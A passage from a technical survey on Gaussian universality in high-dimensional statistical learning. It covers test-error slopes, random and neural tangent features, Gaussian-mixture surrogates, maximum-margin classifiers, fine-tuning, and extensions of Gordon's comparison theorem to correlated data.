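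The guarantee applies to coverage averaged over coordinates. In the sparse example it still implies 95 per cent coverage among the zero and the non-zero coefficients separately, since each group makes up a fixed share of the total. It does not apply to a single coefficient chosen in advance, such as the effect of a particular drug. With 5,000 features, 70 intervals could all miss their targets and lower average coverage by at most 1.4 percentage points. For Gaussian features and noise, Bellec and Zhang proved coverage for individual coordinates. In 2022, Han and Shen left open the corresponding question for other designs.

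### Test error as a slope

The transfer theorem relies on independent entries. Saeed and Montanari, whose training-loss theorem allows dependent features, find the test error from minimum values alone. Return to features with variance of order 1 and parameter vectors of bounded length. Let $\widehat R(\theta;X)$ be the training loss including any penalty, and let $R(\theta)$ be the test error of a fixed vector $\theta$. Add a small multiple of the test error to the training loss, and call the minimum

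$$M_X(s)=\min_\theta\big\{\widehat R(\theta;X)+s\,R(\theta)\big\}.$$

The original minimiser $\hat\theta$ is one of the candidates, so $M_X(s)\le M_X(0)+s\,R(\hat\theta)$ for every $s$, positive or negative. Using this at $s$ and at $-s$ gives, for $s>0$,

$$\frac{M_X(s)-M_X(0)}{s}\ \le\ R(\hat\theta)\ \le\ \frac{M_X(0)-M_X(-s)}{s}.$$

The test error therefore lies between two slopes of the minimum value.

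Since $R(\theta)$ does not depend on the training sample, the added term acts like part of the penalty, and the training-loss theorem applies to $M_X(s)$. On a domain of Gaussianity, the test error of a fixed $\theta$ is nearly the same for the actual features and for the surrogate, so the same $R$ can be used in both problems. If $M_G(s)$ converges to $m(s)$ for the surrogate, then $M_X(s)$ has the same limit. If $m$ also has a derivative at zero, both slopes approach $m'(0)$ as $s$ shrinks, and so does the test error. The perturbed model cannot be fitted in practice because it contains the unknown test error.

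In the ridge example with two samples per feature, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives limiting minimum values of 0.368, 0.500 and 0.625 for $s=-0.1$, $0$ and $0.1$. The test error lies between the slopes on either side of $s=0$, which are 1.25 and 1.32. With $s=\pm0.01$, the range narrows to 1.277 to 1.284, and the exact limit is 1.281.

The test error is therefore universal if the assumptions of the training-loss theorem hold and the limit $m(s)$ exists and is differentiable at zero. Saeed and Montanari also allow either of the two conditions mentioned earlier, a gap in the Gaussian training loss or convexity, in place of the condition on $m(s)$.

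The gap condition requires the Gaussian training loss to converge. It also requires a number $R_*$ such that, for each $\alpha>0$, there is a $\kappa>0$ for which every vector whose test error differs from $R_*$ by at least $\alpha$ has a training loss at least $\kappa$ above the minimum. This is the gap in the transfer theorem. For small $s$, the term $sR(\theta)$ is too small to offset a difference of $\kappa$ in training loss, so the minimiser of the perturbed Gaussian problem has a test error within $\alpha$ of $R_*$. Hence $M_G(s)$ differs from $M_G(0)+sR_*$ by at most about $\alpha|s|$, and by universality, the slopes for the actual data are within about $\alpha$ of $R_*$.

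The convexity condition is the easiest to check. It requires a convex loss and constraint set, a strongly convex penalty, and convergence of the training loss and test error in the Gaussian problem. Strong convexity makes the training loss grow at least quadratically with distance from the minimiser. A vector with a clearly different test error must lie some distance from the minimiser, so there is a gap between its training loss and the minimum. All the convergence requirements concern Gaussian data, so the CGMT can help to verify them. Unlike Han and Shen's theorem, these results give no convergence rate, but the conditions other than convexity allow non-convex losses.

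### Models that fit the training data exactly

When many vectors fit the training data exactly, as in unpenalised least squares with $p>n$, the limit $m(s)$ typically has a corner at zero. Its right-hand slope there is the smallest test error among the exact fits, and its left-hand slope is the largest.

Saeed and Montanari prove that both ends of this range are universal under a continuity condition. In the Gaussian problem, let $\rho(t)$ be the limit of the smallest test error among vectors with training loss at most $t$. Suppose that exact fits exist with probability tending to one, and that $\rho(t)$ exists for small $t$ and is continuous at $t=0$. Then, for the actual data, the smallest test error among vectors with training loss at most $t$ approaches $\rho(0)$ as $n\to\infty$ first and then $t\to0$. The same argument covers the largest test error.

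Linear regression with twice as many features as samples shows how wide the range of test errors can be. Take uncorrelated features of variance 1, noise of variance 1 and $\|\theta^\star\|=1$. A vector $\theta$ fits the data exactly if its error $w=\theta-\theta^\star$ satisfies $Xw=\varepsilon$. For Gaussian features, the shortest such $w$ has an average squared length of $n/(p-n-1)$, which tends to 1. The test error is $1+\|w\|^2$, so no exact fit has a limiting test error below 2. Among exact fits with $\|\theta\|\le 2$, the largest test error tends to 7.24. Coin-flip features give the same range if $\theta^\star$ and the candidates are delocalised.

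Universality of the range does not determine the test error of the particular vector an algorithm selects. One can isolate the shortest exact fit, for example, by tightening the bound on the length. As the bound falls from 2 towards $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$, both ends of the range converge to 2.5, the limiting test error of that fit. Maximum-margin classification also selects one of many vectors that fit the training data perfectly, and Saeed and Montanari, with Ruan and Sohn, later built on these results to prove universality for it.

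## Features made by random networks, and data in classes

The coordinates of a feature vector often depend on each other. Random features are a standard example. A researcher starts from an input vector $z\in\mathbb R^d$, such as the pixels of an image, and computes

$$x=\sigma(F^\top z),$$

where $F$ is a $d\times p$ matrix of random weights and the activation function $\sigma$, for instance tanh, acts on each coordinate. The result is a neural network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random initial values, so that only the second-layer weights $\theta$ have to be fitted. All $p$ features depend on the same $d$ inputs, which rules out swapping them one entry at a time.

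### A linear surrogate for random features

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the columns $f_j$ of $F$ are independent random unit vectors. The features $x_j$ and $x_k$ are then functions of two standard Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho=f_j^\top f_k$. Expanding $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials of the Gaussian distribution, gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,x_k)=\mu_1^2\rho+c_2^2\rho^2+c_3^2\rho^3+\dots,\qquad \mu_1=\mathbb E[Z\sigma(Z)].$$

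For two different features, $\rho$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the linear term dominates. For $j=k$ all terms count, and they add up to the variance of $\sigma(Z)$. The surrogate that Hu and Lu use therefore keeps the linear part and replaces the rest with independent noise:

$$g=\mu_0\mathbf 1+\mu_1F^\top z+\mu_2h,\qquad \mu_0=\mathbb E[\sigma(Z)],\qquad \mu_2^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(Z)^2]-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2,$$

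with $h$ a standard Gaussian vector independent of $z$. For tanh, $\mu_0=0$, $\mu_1\approx0.61$ and $\mu_2\approx0.17$, so the linear part carries 93 per cent of the variance. With 100 inputs, a typical correlation between two columns is 0.1, and the surrogate then gets the covariance of the two features right to within 0.1 per cent.

Small errors in $p^2$ entries can still add up. The quadratic terms $c_2^2\rho^2$ are all positive with average $c_2^2/d$, and they form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is of order $p/d$. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that $\mathbb E[\sigma''(Z)]=0$, which makes $c_2$ zero and removes these terms. Odd functions such as tanh satisfy this condition. Hu and Lu assume an odd activation function but expect their result to hold more widely. In their simulations with 200 inputs and 600 samples, ridge regression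 on features from the function $\max(x,0)$, which is not odd, had nearly the same training and test errors as on the surrogate. The linear surrogate requires the number of samples to grow in proportion to $d$. It can fail with samples of order $d^2$, as *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* explains.

The labels usually depend on the input rather than the features, for instance through $\beta^\top z$ with a unit vector $\beta$, so the surrogate contains the same $z$. Given $F$, the vectors $z$ and $g$ are jointly Gaussian, so $\beta^\top z$ equals a linear function of $g$ plus independent Gaussian noise. The surrogate problem is therefore an ordinary regression or classification problem with extra noise. When the activation is tanh and the number of features equals the input dimension, this noise makes up about 24 per cent of the variance of $\beta^\top z$, even if the labels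 themselves are noiseless.

For random features, Saeed and Montanari use the domain of Gaussianity

$$\|\theta\|_2\le R,\qquad \max_j|\theta_j|\le Rp^{-\alpha},$$

for some fixed $\alpha>0$. A vector with a single non-zero coordinate lies outside it. Its test score is a multiple of $\tanh(f_j^\top z)$, which is bounded, whereas the surrogate's score is Gaussian. On this domain, their training-loss theorem extends Hu and Lu's result to non-convex losses.

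Hu and Lu find the test error by perturbing the training objective, as in the slope argument of the previous section, but with two perturbations. One slope gives the variance of the test score and the other gives its covariance with $\beta^\top z$. Both variables are Gaussian in the limit, so these two numbers determine the test error.

### Learning curves for general penalties

Given $F$, the surrogate features have covariance $\mu_1^2F^\top F+\mu_2^2I$. Whitening them would mix the coordinates in the penalty, so a single application of the CGMT leaves a $p$-dimensional proximal operator for every standard penalty except ridge. Bosch, Panahi and colleagues (2023), in *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization*, avoid this by applying the theorem more than once, which they can do because they assume $F$ is Gaussian. They study the squared loss, with responses equal to $x^\top\theta^\star$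 plus noise.

Let $w=\theta-\theta^\star$. The first application of the theorem removes the randomness of the samples and leaves a problem in $w$ and a few scalars. $F$ enters this problem only through the $d$-dimensional vector $Fw$, inside a convex function. Writing that function as a maximum over a vector $v$ leaves $F$ only in the product $v^\top Fw$, so the result is another primary problem. A second application replaces $F$ with two Gaussian vectors and leaves a problem in four scalars, two to maximise and two to minimise over, whose explicit objective contains the Moreau envelope of the penalty. Although the features are correlated, each fitted coefficient behaves like the one-dimensional proximal operator of the penalty applied to $\theta_j^\star+sZ_j$. The four scalars determine the noise level $s$ and the step size of the operator.

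Hu and Lu's theorem requires a penalty with three derivatives, so Bosch and colleagues have to extend it to carry the formula over to the actual features. They uniformly approximate a penalty with corners by smooth, strongly convex ones, which covers the elastic net. They then remove the ridge part to get the pure Lasso penalty, but this step requires the solution to be sparse enough.

### Neural tangent features

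A network with $m$ hidden units computes $\sum_ia_i\sigma(u_i^\top z)$. If training moves the first-layer weights $u_i$ only slightly from their random initial values $f_i$, the output is nearly linear in the changes. The features of this linear model are the derivatives of the output, up to the factors $a_i$:

$$x=\big(\sigma'(f_1^\top z)\,z,\ \dots,\ \sigma'(f_m^\top z)\,z\big)\in\mathbb R^{md}.$$

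These are the neural tangent features. Saeed and Montanari let $m$ and $d$ grow in proportion, so $p=md$ and the number of samples are both of order $d^2$. The feature vectors lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in a much higher-dimensional space. Their distribution is far from Gaussian, but universality only requires their projections to be approximately Gaussian.

To state the condition, arrange the parameter vector as a $d\times m$ matrix $T_\theta$ whose $i$-th column holds the coefficients for hidden unit $i$. The test score is then $z^\top T_\theta\,\sigma'(F^\top z)$, and the domain of Gaussianity is

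$$\|T_\theta\|_{\mathrm{op}}\le\frac{R}{\sqrt d},$$

where the operator norm is the largest singular value. The squared length of $\theta$ is the sum of the squared singular values, of which there are at most $d$. If $\theta$ has length of order 1, the largest singular value must be at least of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the condition asks for the length to be spread over many singular directions.

Spreading it over many coordinates is not enough. Let every entry in the first column of $T_\theta$ be $1/\sqrt d$ and all other entries zero. No coordinate exceeds $1/\sqrt d$, which is of order $p^{-1/4}$, so this vector would satisfy the condition for random features. Its score is

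$$\frac{z_1+\dots+z_d}{\sqrt d}\;\sigma'(f_1^\top z),$$

a Gaussian variable multiplied by a function of another, nearly independent one. The product is not Gaussian unless $\sigma'$ has constant size.

According to Saeed and Montanari, no comparable universality result for neural tangent features existed before theirs, even for convex losses. Their theorem assumes that $\mathbb E[\sigma'(Z)]$ and $\mathbb E[Z\sigma'(Z)]$ are both zero, which simplifies the estimates. The first assumption excludes every increasing activation function, including tanh.

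### A test with a non-convex loss

The simulation in which training and test errors differed but each matched its Gaussian counterpart used both kinds of features, with tanh as the activation function. Saeed and Montanari drew Gaussian inputs and set the response to $\beta^\top z$ plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, clipped to the interval from $-1$ to 1. They then minimised

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\tanh(\theta^\top x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

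which is not convex in $\theta$ because tanh levels off. There were 200 samples throughout, while the number of features varied. The random features came from 100 inputs with $\lambda=0.0002$, and the neural tangent features from 30 inputs with $\lambda=0.02$. For each number of features they averaged the training and test errors over 100 repetitions, and did the same for Gaussian features with matching covariance. For neural tangent features the close agreement goes beyond the theorem, which does not cover tanh.

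They also checked whether the minimiser lay in the domain of Gaussianity, on which the theorem relies, because the minimisation was unconstrained and nothing forced it there. They compared the minimiser's largest coordinate with its length for random features, and its operator norm with its length for neural tangent features. As the problem grew, both comparisons were consistent with a minimiser inside the domain.

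### Proving that a minimiser is delocalised

Saeed and Montanari prove two results that remove the artificial constraint. The first concerns models with no penalty and at least $(1+\delta)n$ features, for some fixed $\delta>0$. If some minimiser of the training loss has bounded length, then with high probability there is also one whose largest coordinate is at most a constant times $p^{-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha<1/8$. This is plausible because a vector of bounded length has only a few large coordinates. One can set these to zero and make up for their contribution to the $n$ predictions with small changes to many of the others, which leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged. The result covers random features and, under conditions on the covariance, linear transformations of independent entries. It implies that the minimum training loss tends to zero for the actual data if and only if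 it does for the surrogate.

The second result allows a separable penalty but requires independent, identically distributed features. Consider vectors of length at most $D$. At most $k$ coordinates of such a vector can exceed $D/\sqrt k$ in size, so every vector is delocalised apart from a small set of coordinates. Saeed and Montanari choose $k$ to grow with $n$ but more slowly than $n$, and ask for three things:

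- The minimum training loss for Gaussian features converges to a constant.
- Some delocalised vectors come arbitrarily close to that constant.
- The minimum does not fall below the constant if $k$ of the Gaussian features, chosen in the least favourable way, are replaced with actual ones.

The minimum for the actual data then has the same limit. It cannot be higher, because the delocalised vectors do equally well on both kinds of data, and the third condition prevents the few large coordinates from making it lower. Since $k/n$ tends to zero, that condition often follows from a classical uniform convergence argument. Saeed and Montanari use Gordon's theorem to verify all three conditions for ridge-penalised regression with a convex loss, and for unpenalised regression with a strictly convex loss. Both results require the largest true coefficient to tend to zero.

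### One surrogate per class

In classification, the data often come from several groups, and a single Gaussian surrogate can lose the information that separates them. *Universality in Transfer Learning for Linear Models* (Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely classes whose features are standard Gaussian around the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Classifying by the sign of $\mu^\top x$ gives an error of 16 per cent if $\|\mu\|=1$ and 2.3 per cent if $\|\mu\|=2$. Together, the features have mean zero and covariance $I+\mu\mu^\top$. A single Gaussian with these moments has no classes, and its covariance determines the line through the two centres but not which label belongs to which side.

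Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, therefore give each class its own surrogate. If class $c$ has probability $\rho_c$, mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, the surrogate data come from the Gaussian mixture

$$g\sim\sum_c\rho_c\,\mathcal N(\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

The label may depend on the class in any way, on a few projections of the features, and on noise. The main assumption is a domain of Gaussianity within each class, meaning that the projection $\theta^\top x$ is close to Gaussian given the class, uniformly over all candidate vectors $\theta$. Its overall distribution may still have several peaks. Under this assumption, the minimum training loss has the same limit for the data as for the Gaussian mixture. The proof uses Saeed and Montanari's continuous path, moving each sample towards a Gaussian of its own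 class.

A second theorem in the same work covers other properties of the fitted model, including the test error. It requires the minimum of a perturbed objective to have a differentiable limit in the Gaussian mixture problem, as in the slope argument. The theorem also applies to several models fitted to the same data, such as the members of an ensemble. Ghane and colleagues overlook it when they write that Dandi and colleagues establish universality of the training error but not of the test error.

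Dandi and colleagues verify the assumption for random features of inputs that themselves form a Gaussian mixture. A class mean $\mu_c$ in the input shifts the argument of hidden unit $j$ by $f_j^\top\mu_c$, so within a class each unit has its own activation function, $\sigma(\,\cdot+f_j^\top\mu_c)$. Each shift is of order $1/\sqrt d$, but the shifts of all $p$ units together separate the classes. One can absorb the class covariance into the weights. The remaining problem is close to the central limit theorem that Hu and Lu proved, which also holds if the units have different activation functions.

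Dandi and colleagues trained a generative network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of ten types of clothing, and used it to produce new labelled images. They passed these images through 1,176 random tanh features and fitted logistic and ridge regression to tell odd-numbered types from even-numbered ones. A mixture of ten Gaussians with the same means and covariances gave almost the same training and test errors across a range of sample sizes. The mixture needs one Gaussian for each type of clothing, although there are only two labels. The images were synthetic, and no proof covers generators with trained weights. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) examines further conditions under which a single Gaussian can replace a whole mixture.

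### Universality of the maximum margin

The margin $\min_iy_ix_i^\top\theta$ is a minimum over the samples and not an average, so the theorems on empirical risk minimisation do not apply directly to maximum-margin classifiers. Montanari and colleagues connect the two through the function

$$D(c)=\min_{\|\theta\|\le1}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(c-y_ix_i^\top\theta\big)_+^2,$$

which is zero exactly when a margin of $c$ is achievable. For fixed $c$ this is an empirical risk, and Saeed and Montanari's theorem shows that it is universal once a leave-one-out argument has established that the minimiser is delocalised.

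If $c$ exceeds the limiting margin for Gaussian features, $D(c)$ stays above a positive constant for the surrogate, and hence for the actual data, so a margin of $c$ is impossible. This proves one half of the result. The other half is harder because $D(c)$ can be tiny without being zero. With 10,000 samples, a vector that reaches the margin $c$ on all samples but one, and falls short by 1 on that one, gives $D(c)\le0.0001$.

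To exclude this, Montanari and colleagues turn the margin into a weighted average. By the minimax theorem it equals

$$\min_u\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^nu_iy_ix_i\Big\|\quad\text{over}\quad u_i\ge0,\ \ \sum_iu_i=1 .$$

The samples with positive weight at the optimum $u^\star$ are the support vectors. With high probability, the norm in this formula is at least $c_1\sqrt n\,\|u\|-c_2$ for every choice of weights, whereas equal weights $1/n$ make it at most a constant $c_3$. The optimum can do no worse than equal weights, so

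$$\|u^\star\|\le\frac{C}{\sqrt n},\qquad C=\frac{c_2+c_3}{c_1}.$$

Weights that sum to 1 can be this short only if at least $n/C^2$ of them are positive, so the number of support vectors is proportional to the number of samples. No small group of samples determines the margin. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\text{margin}\ \ge\ c-\min_{\|\theta\|\le1}\sum_iu_i^\star\big(c-y_ix_i^\top\theta\big)_+\ \ge\ c-C\sqrt{D(c)} .$$

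For $c$ below the Gaussian limit, $D(c)$ tends to zero, and the margin is at least $c$ up to a vanishing error. Montanari and colleagues also state that every weight is at most of order $1/n$. That claim does not follow from the bound on $\|u^\star\|$, but the argument works without it.

The proof for the test error first shows that the maximum-margin vector is delocalised, so its score on a fresh sample is nearly Gaussian. The test error then depends only on the angle between the fitted and true vectors, measured with the feature covariance. Two perturbed problems give the two inner products that determine this angle.

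The theorem holds for random features and for independent subgaussian features with variances bounded away from zero and infinity. The separation threshold and limiting margin found earlier for purely random labels therefore also apply to coin-flip features. Liang and Sur had already shown for random features that the $\ell_1$ margin, which boosting maximises, agrees with the surrogate's.

A lower bound on the excess error also carries over from Gaussian to independent features. Under mild conditions on how the labels depend on the features, the classification error of the maximum-margin classifier exceeds the smallest possible error by at least a constant times $n/p$. The classifier can therefore come close to that minimum only with many more features than samples. It does so if the covariance has many small eigenvalues that decay slowly and the signal has little weight in the corresponding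 directions.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Ghane and colleagues use universality to study transfer learning, in which a user adapts a model trained on one task to another task with few samples. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained parameter vector of a linear model with more parameters than target samples. Stochastic gradient descent started at $\theta_0$ converges to the exact fit closest to it:

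$$\min_\theta\|\theta-\theta_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad X\theta=y .$$

Their universality theorem covers this problem, versions of it that replace the distance with another strongly convex objective, and least squares with a strongly convex penalty. The samples may come from a fixed number of classes, each with its own Gaussian surrogate. The theorem requires projections of the features to have six suitably bounded moments, rather than subgaussian tails, and quadratic forms in the features to concentrate around their means. Class means may be as large as the random part of the features, whereas Dandi and colleagues require the class means to have bounded length.

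The theorem also requires the responses to be independent of the design matrix. In regression, this holds after subtracting $X\theta^\star$ from the responses, which leaves only the noise. In classification, it holds when each label is just the name of the class. Logistic labels do not meet the requirement because they depend on the features within a class.

For regression with uncorrelated features, the effect of fine-tuning has a simple form. Let $E_0$ be the excess prediction error of $\theta_0$, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $\gamma=p/n>1$. If the error of $\theta_0$ has no preferred direction, the excess error after fine-tuning tends to

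$$E_1=\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)E_0+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}.$$

Fine-tuning on $n$ samples removes the part of the initial error that lies in the span of their feature vectors, which is a fraction $n/p$ of the total. Fitting their noise exactly adds the second term. Fine-tuning helps only if $\sigma^2<E_0$ and $\gamma>E_0/(E_0-\sigma^2)$. With 1,000 parameters, $E_0=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, fine-tuning on 100 samples lowers the error to 0.93, and on 500 samples to 0.75, the lowest value possible, but 800 samples raise it to 1.20. Correlated features make the error larger for the same $\gamma$, $E_0$ and $\sigma^2$. In simulations with 1,000 parameters, Gaussian, Bernoulli and chi-squared entries all gave errors close to the predictions.

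For classification, Ghane and colleagues first rescale $\theta_0$ to fit the new labels as well as possible, which leaves its classification error unchanged. They then solve the Gaussian problem with a multi-class version of the CGMT. For two classes with the same uncorrelated noise, their formula gives the following errors after fine-tuning a classifier with an initial error of 30 per cent.

| Smallest possible error | 2 parameters per sample | 5 parameters per sample | 20 parameters per sample |
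|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 39% | 35% | 32% |
| 16% | 32% | 30% | 30% |
| 6% | 20% | 21% | 26% |

When the classes overlap heavily, fine-tuning to an exact fit makes the classifier worse at all three ratios. When they are well separated, it helps most with relatively many target samples. In the middle row, the error falls slightly below its starting value, to 29.7 per cent at 5 parameters per sample and 29.8 per cent at 20.

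## Versions of the theorem for correlated data

Universality replaces the data with a Gaussian surrogate that has the same covariances. If a data set contains several records of each patient, the corresponding rows of the surrogate are correlated. If two hospitals measure the same features with different equipment, their rows have different covariances. Thrampoulidis and colleagues' version of the CGMT covers neither case, because it requires a matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries.

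### When a change of variables is enough

Whitening removes a covariance $\Sigma$ between features if it is the same for every sample. A similar step can remove correlation between samples. Let $H$ be a Gaussian $n\times p$ matrix with mean zero and

$$\operatorname{Cov}(H_{ij},H_{i'j'})=\Omega_{ii'}\,\Sigma_{jj'} ,$$

where the $n\times n$ matrix $\Omega$ describes the samples and the $p\times p$ matrix $\Sigma$ the features. Then $H$ has the same distribution as $\Omega^{1/2}G\Sigma^{1/2}$, so $u^\top Hw$ becomes $(\Omega^{1/2}u)^\top G(\Sigma^{1/2}w)$ and the original theorem applies in the new variables. An example is a time series in which every feature equals $a$ times its previous value plus fresh noise, with the same $a$ for all features. In that case $\Omega_{ii'}=a^{|i-i'|}$.

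A change of variables also suffices for matrix sensing, where the unknown is a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix $\Theta^\star$ of low rank $r$. The observations are $y_i=\langle A_i,\Theta^\star\rangle/\sqrt n+\varepsilon_i$, where $\langle A,B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Agterberg and Vidal (2025), in *A High-Dimensional Statistical Theory for Convex and Nonconvex Matrix Sensing*, take the $A_i$ to be symmetric with independent Gaussian entries, of variance 1 on the diagonal and $\tfrac12$ above it. Their primary and auxiliary problems are

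$$\min_W\max_u\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^nu_i\langle A_i,W\rangle+\psi(W,u)\Big\},\qquad
\min_W\max_u\big\{\|W\|_F\,g^\top u+\|u\|\langle H,W\rangle+\psi(W,u)\big\},$$

where $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $H$ is another random matrix of the same kind as the $A_i$. The factor in the probability bounds stays 2. For symmetric $W$, this is the original theorem in different notation. List the diagonal entries of $W$ together with $\sqrt2$ times the entries above the diagonal, do the same for $A_i$, and $\langle A_i,W\rangle$ becomes an ordinary inner product with a standard Gaussian vector.

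The matrix form is useful because it leads to statements about eigenvalues. Agterberg and Vidal compare a convex and a non-convex estimator. The convex one minimises the squared loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the eigenvalues, over matrices without negative eigenvalues. The non-convex one minimises the squared loss without a penalty, over matrices of the form $VV^\top$, where $V$ is $d\times r$. For fixed $r$, a strong enough signal and $d\ll n\ll d^2$, both behave like estimates computed from the noisy matrix $\Theta^\star+\sigma H$. The convex estimator subtracts $\lambda$ from each eigenvalue of this matrix and sets negative results to zero, while every local minimum of the non-convex problem keeps the $r$ largest eigenvalues unchanged. Asymptotically, the squared error of the non-convex estimator is never larger than that of the convex one.

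The CGMT applies only to the convex problem. To extend the analysis to the non-convex problem, Agterberg and Vidal show that adding a penalty to it makes its local minima agree with the convex solution. They then add $\lambda$ back to the $r$ non-zero eigenvalues and show that the result is close to a local minimum without the penalty. The comparison assumes the user knows $r$, and it reversed in simulations with a signal-to-noise ratio of one half. They expect the results to hold for non-Gaussian measurements but do not prove it.

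### Samples from several sources

Whitening fails if two covariances are present at once, because a change of variables that makes the features of one hospital uncorrelated generally leaves those of the other correlated. Akhtiamov, Ghane and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Gaussian Min-Max Theorem and its Applications*, allow $M$ groups of samples with covariances $\Sigma_1,\dots,\Sigma_M$. Let $u_l$ be the part of $u$ that belongs to group $l$, and let the $G_l$ be independent standard Gaussian matrices. The primary problem is

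$$\min_w\max_u\Big\{\sum_{l=1}^Mu_l^\top G_l\Sigma_l^{1/2}w+\psi(w,u)\Big\},$$

and the auxiliary problem has a separate pair of Gaussian vectors for each group:

$$\min_w\max_u\Big\{\sum_{l=1}^M\Big(\|\Sigma_l^{1/2}w\|\,g_l^\top u_l+\|u_l\|\,h_l^\top\Sigma_l^{1/2}w\Big)+\psi(w,u)\Big\}.$$

All groups share the same $w$, so the problem does not split into $M$ ordinary ones. In an earlier extension by Dhifallah and Lu, each group has its own vector $w_l$.

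Akhtiamov and colleagues first apply the theorem to regression in which several devices measure the same linear model with different covariances and noise levels. The auxiliary problem reduces to one over $4M$ scalars. The fitted vector behaves like a proximal operator of the penalty, in which a weighted sum of the $\Sigma_l$ determines how much the penalty shrinks each direction. In simulations with three devices, 100 samples from each, and 50, 100 or 150 features, the predicted training and test errors of ridge regression closely matched the observed ones.

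The theorem also covers Gaussian mixtures in which each class has its own covariance, which are the surrogates that class-wise universality produces. One experiment used 300 samples, 700 features and a squared loss with a ridge penalty. The covariance of class $c$ was $9I+\nu_c\nu_c^\top$, where the entries of the random vector $\nu_c$ had variance 100. The variance along $\nu_c$ was therefore about 70,000, compared with 9 in most other directions, yet the classification error was almost the same as without the $\nu_c$ terms. Akhtiamov and colleagues had predicted this informally from their scalar formula, in which the two high-variance directions contribute little compared with the other 698.

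### Sums of products and the covariance check

Mallory, Huang and Austern (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence*, allow correlation between samples and unequal rows together. They assume

$$\operatorname{Cov}(H_{ij},H_{i'j'})=\sum_{l=1}^M(\Omega_l)_{ii'}(\Sigma_l)_{jj'} ,$$

where every $\Omega_l$ and $\Sigma_l$ is itself a covariance matrix. For samples from several sources, $\Omega_l$ has ones on the diagonal at the samples of group $l$ and zeros elsewhere. The assumption also covers a time series in which half of the features follow the coefficient $a_1$ and the other half $a_2$, with independent noise in the two halves. This requires two terms.

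The primary problem contains $u^\top Hw$. In the auxiliary problem,

$$\sum_{l=1}^M\Big(\|\Sigma_l^{1/2}w\|\,g_l^\top\Omega_l^{1/2}u+\|\Omega_l^{1/2}u\|\,h_l^\top\Sigma_l^{1/2}w\Big)$$

takes its place. Under the same conditions on the sets and on $\psi$ as in the original theorem,

$$\mathbb P(\Phi\le c)\le2^M\,\mathbb P(\phi\le c),\qquad \mathbb P(\Phi\ge c)\le2^M\,\mathbb P(\phi\ge c),$$

and again only the upper-tail bound needs convexity.

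The case $M=2$ shows why the old proof still works. Covariances of independent matrices add, so $H$ has the same distribution as $\Omega_1^{1/2}G_1\Sigma_1^{1/2}+\Omega_2^{1/2}G_2\Sigma_2^{1/2}$ with independent $G_1$ and $G_2$. Write $w_l=\Sigma_l^{1/2}w$ and $u_l=\Omega_l^{1/2}u$, draw two extra standard Gaussian numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$, and define

$$\begin{aligned}
X(w,u)&=\sum_{l=1}^2\big(u_l^\top G_lw_l+z_l\|w_l\|\|u_l\|\big),\\
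Y(w,u)&=\sum_{l=1}^2\big(\|w_l\|\,g_l^\top u_l+\|u_l\|\,h_l^\top w_l\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Both have variance $2\sum_l\|w_l\|^2\|u_l\|^2$. The terms for $l=1$ and $l=2$ are independent, so the covariance of $X$ minus that of $Y$ is a sum of two products of the kind found before:

$$\sum_{l=1}^2\big(\|w_l\|\|w_l'\|-w_l\cdot w_l'\big)\big(\|u_l\|\|u_l'\|-u_l\cdot u_l'\big).$$

No factor is negative. Within a row of Gordon's table, $w=w'$, so $w_l=w_l'$ for both values of $l$ and the sum is zero. Gordon's conditions therefore hold.

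One extra Gaussian number multiplied by $\sqrt{\sum_l\|w_l\|^2\|u_l\|^2}$ would also match the variances, but it would generally make the covariances within a row larger for $X$ than for $Y$, which violates a hypothesis of Gordon's theorem. The proof must therefore remove two Gaussian numbers. Both are negative with probability one quarter, and they can then only lower the objective, so the factor 2 becomes 4. With $M$ terms, the factor is $2^M$. The exchange of minimum and maximum for the upper tail works as before.

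In the gap argument for minimisers, if each of the two auxiliary events fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, the primary minimiser lies in the excluded set with probability at most $2^{M+1}\epsilon$, as Akhtiamov and colleagues state. Mallory and colleagues give $4\epsilon$ for every $M$, which follows from their bounds only when $M=1$. The difference does not affect the limit when $M$ is fixed.

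### One random matrix used several times

A model that predicts $K$ responses from the same features, such as blood pressure and heart rate, has a $p\times K$ matrix $W$ of coefficient errors. The variable $u$ becomes an $n\times K$ matrix $U$, and the primary problem is

$$\min_W\max_U\big\{\operatorname{tr}(U^\top GW)+\psi(W,U)\big\}.$$

Stacking the columns of $W$ and $U$ into vectors gives a large matrix in which $G$ appears $K$ times along the diagonal. The covariance of such a matrix is not, in general, a sum of products. For example, with one sample, one feature and two responses, the large matrix has the same standard Gaussian variable in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. If its covariance were a sum of products, the zero variance of the off-diagonal entries would, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, force the two diagonal entries to be uncorrelated, but their covariance is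 1.

Bosch and Panahi (2025), in *A Novel Convex Gaussian Min Max Theorem for Repeated Features*, study matrices of the form $\sum_kA_k^\top GB_k$, with fixed matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$ and the same $G$ in every term. For $K$ responses, their auxiliary problem is

$$\min_W\max_U\big\{\operatorname{tr}[(W^\top W)^{1/2}FU]+\operatorname{tr}[(U^\top U)^{1/2}HW]+\psi(W,U)\big\},$$

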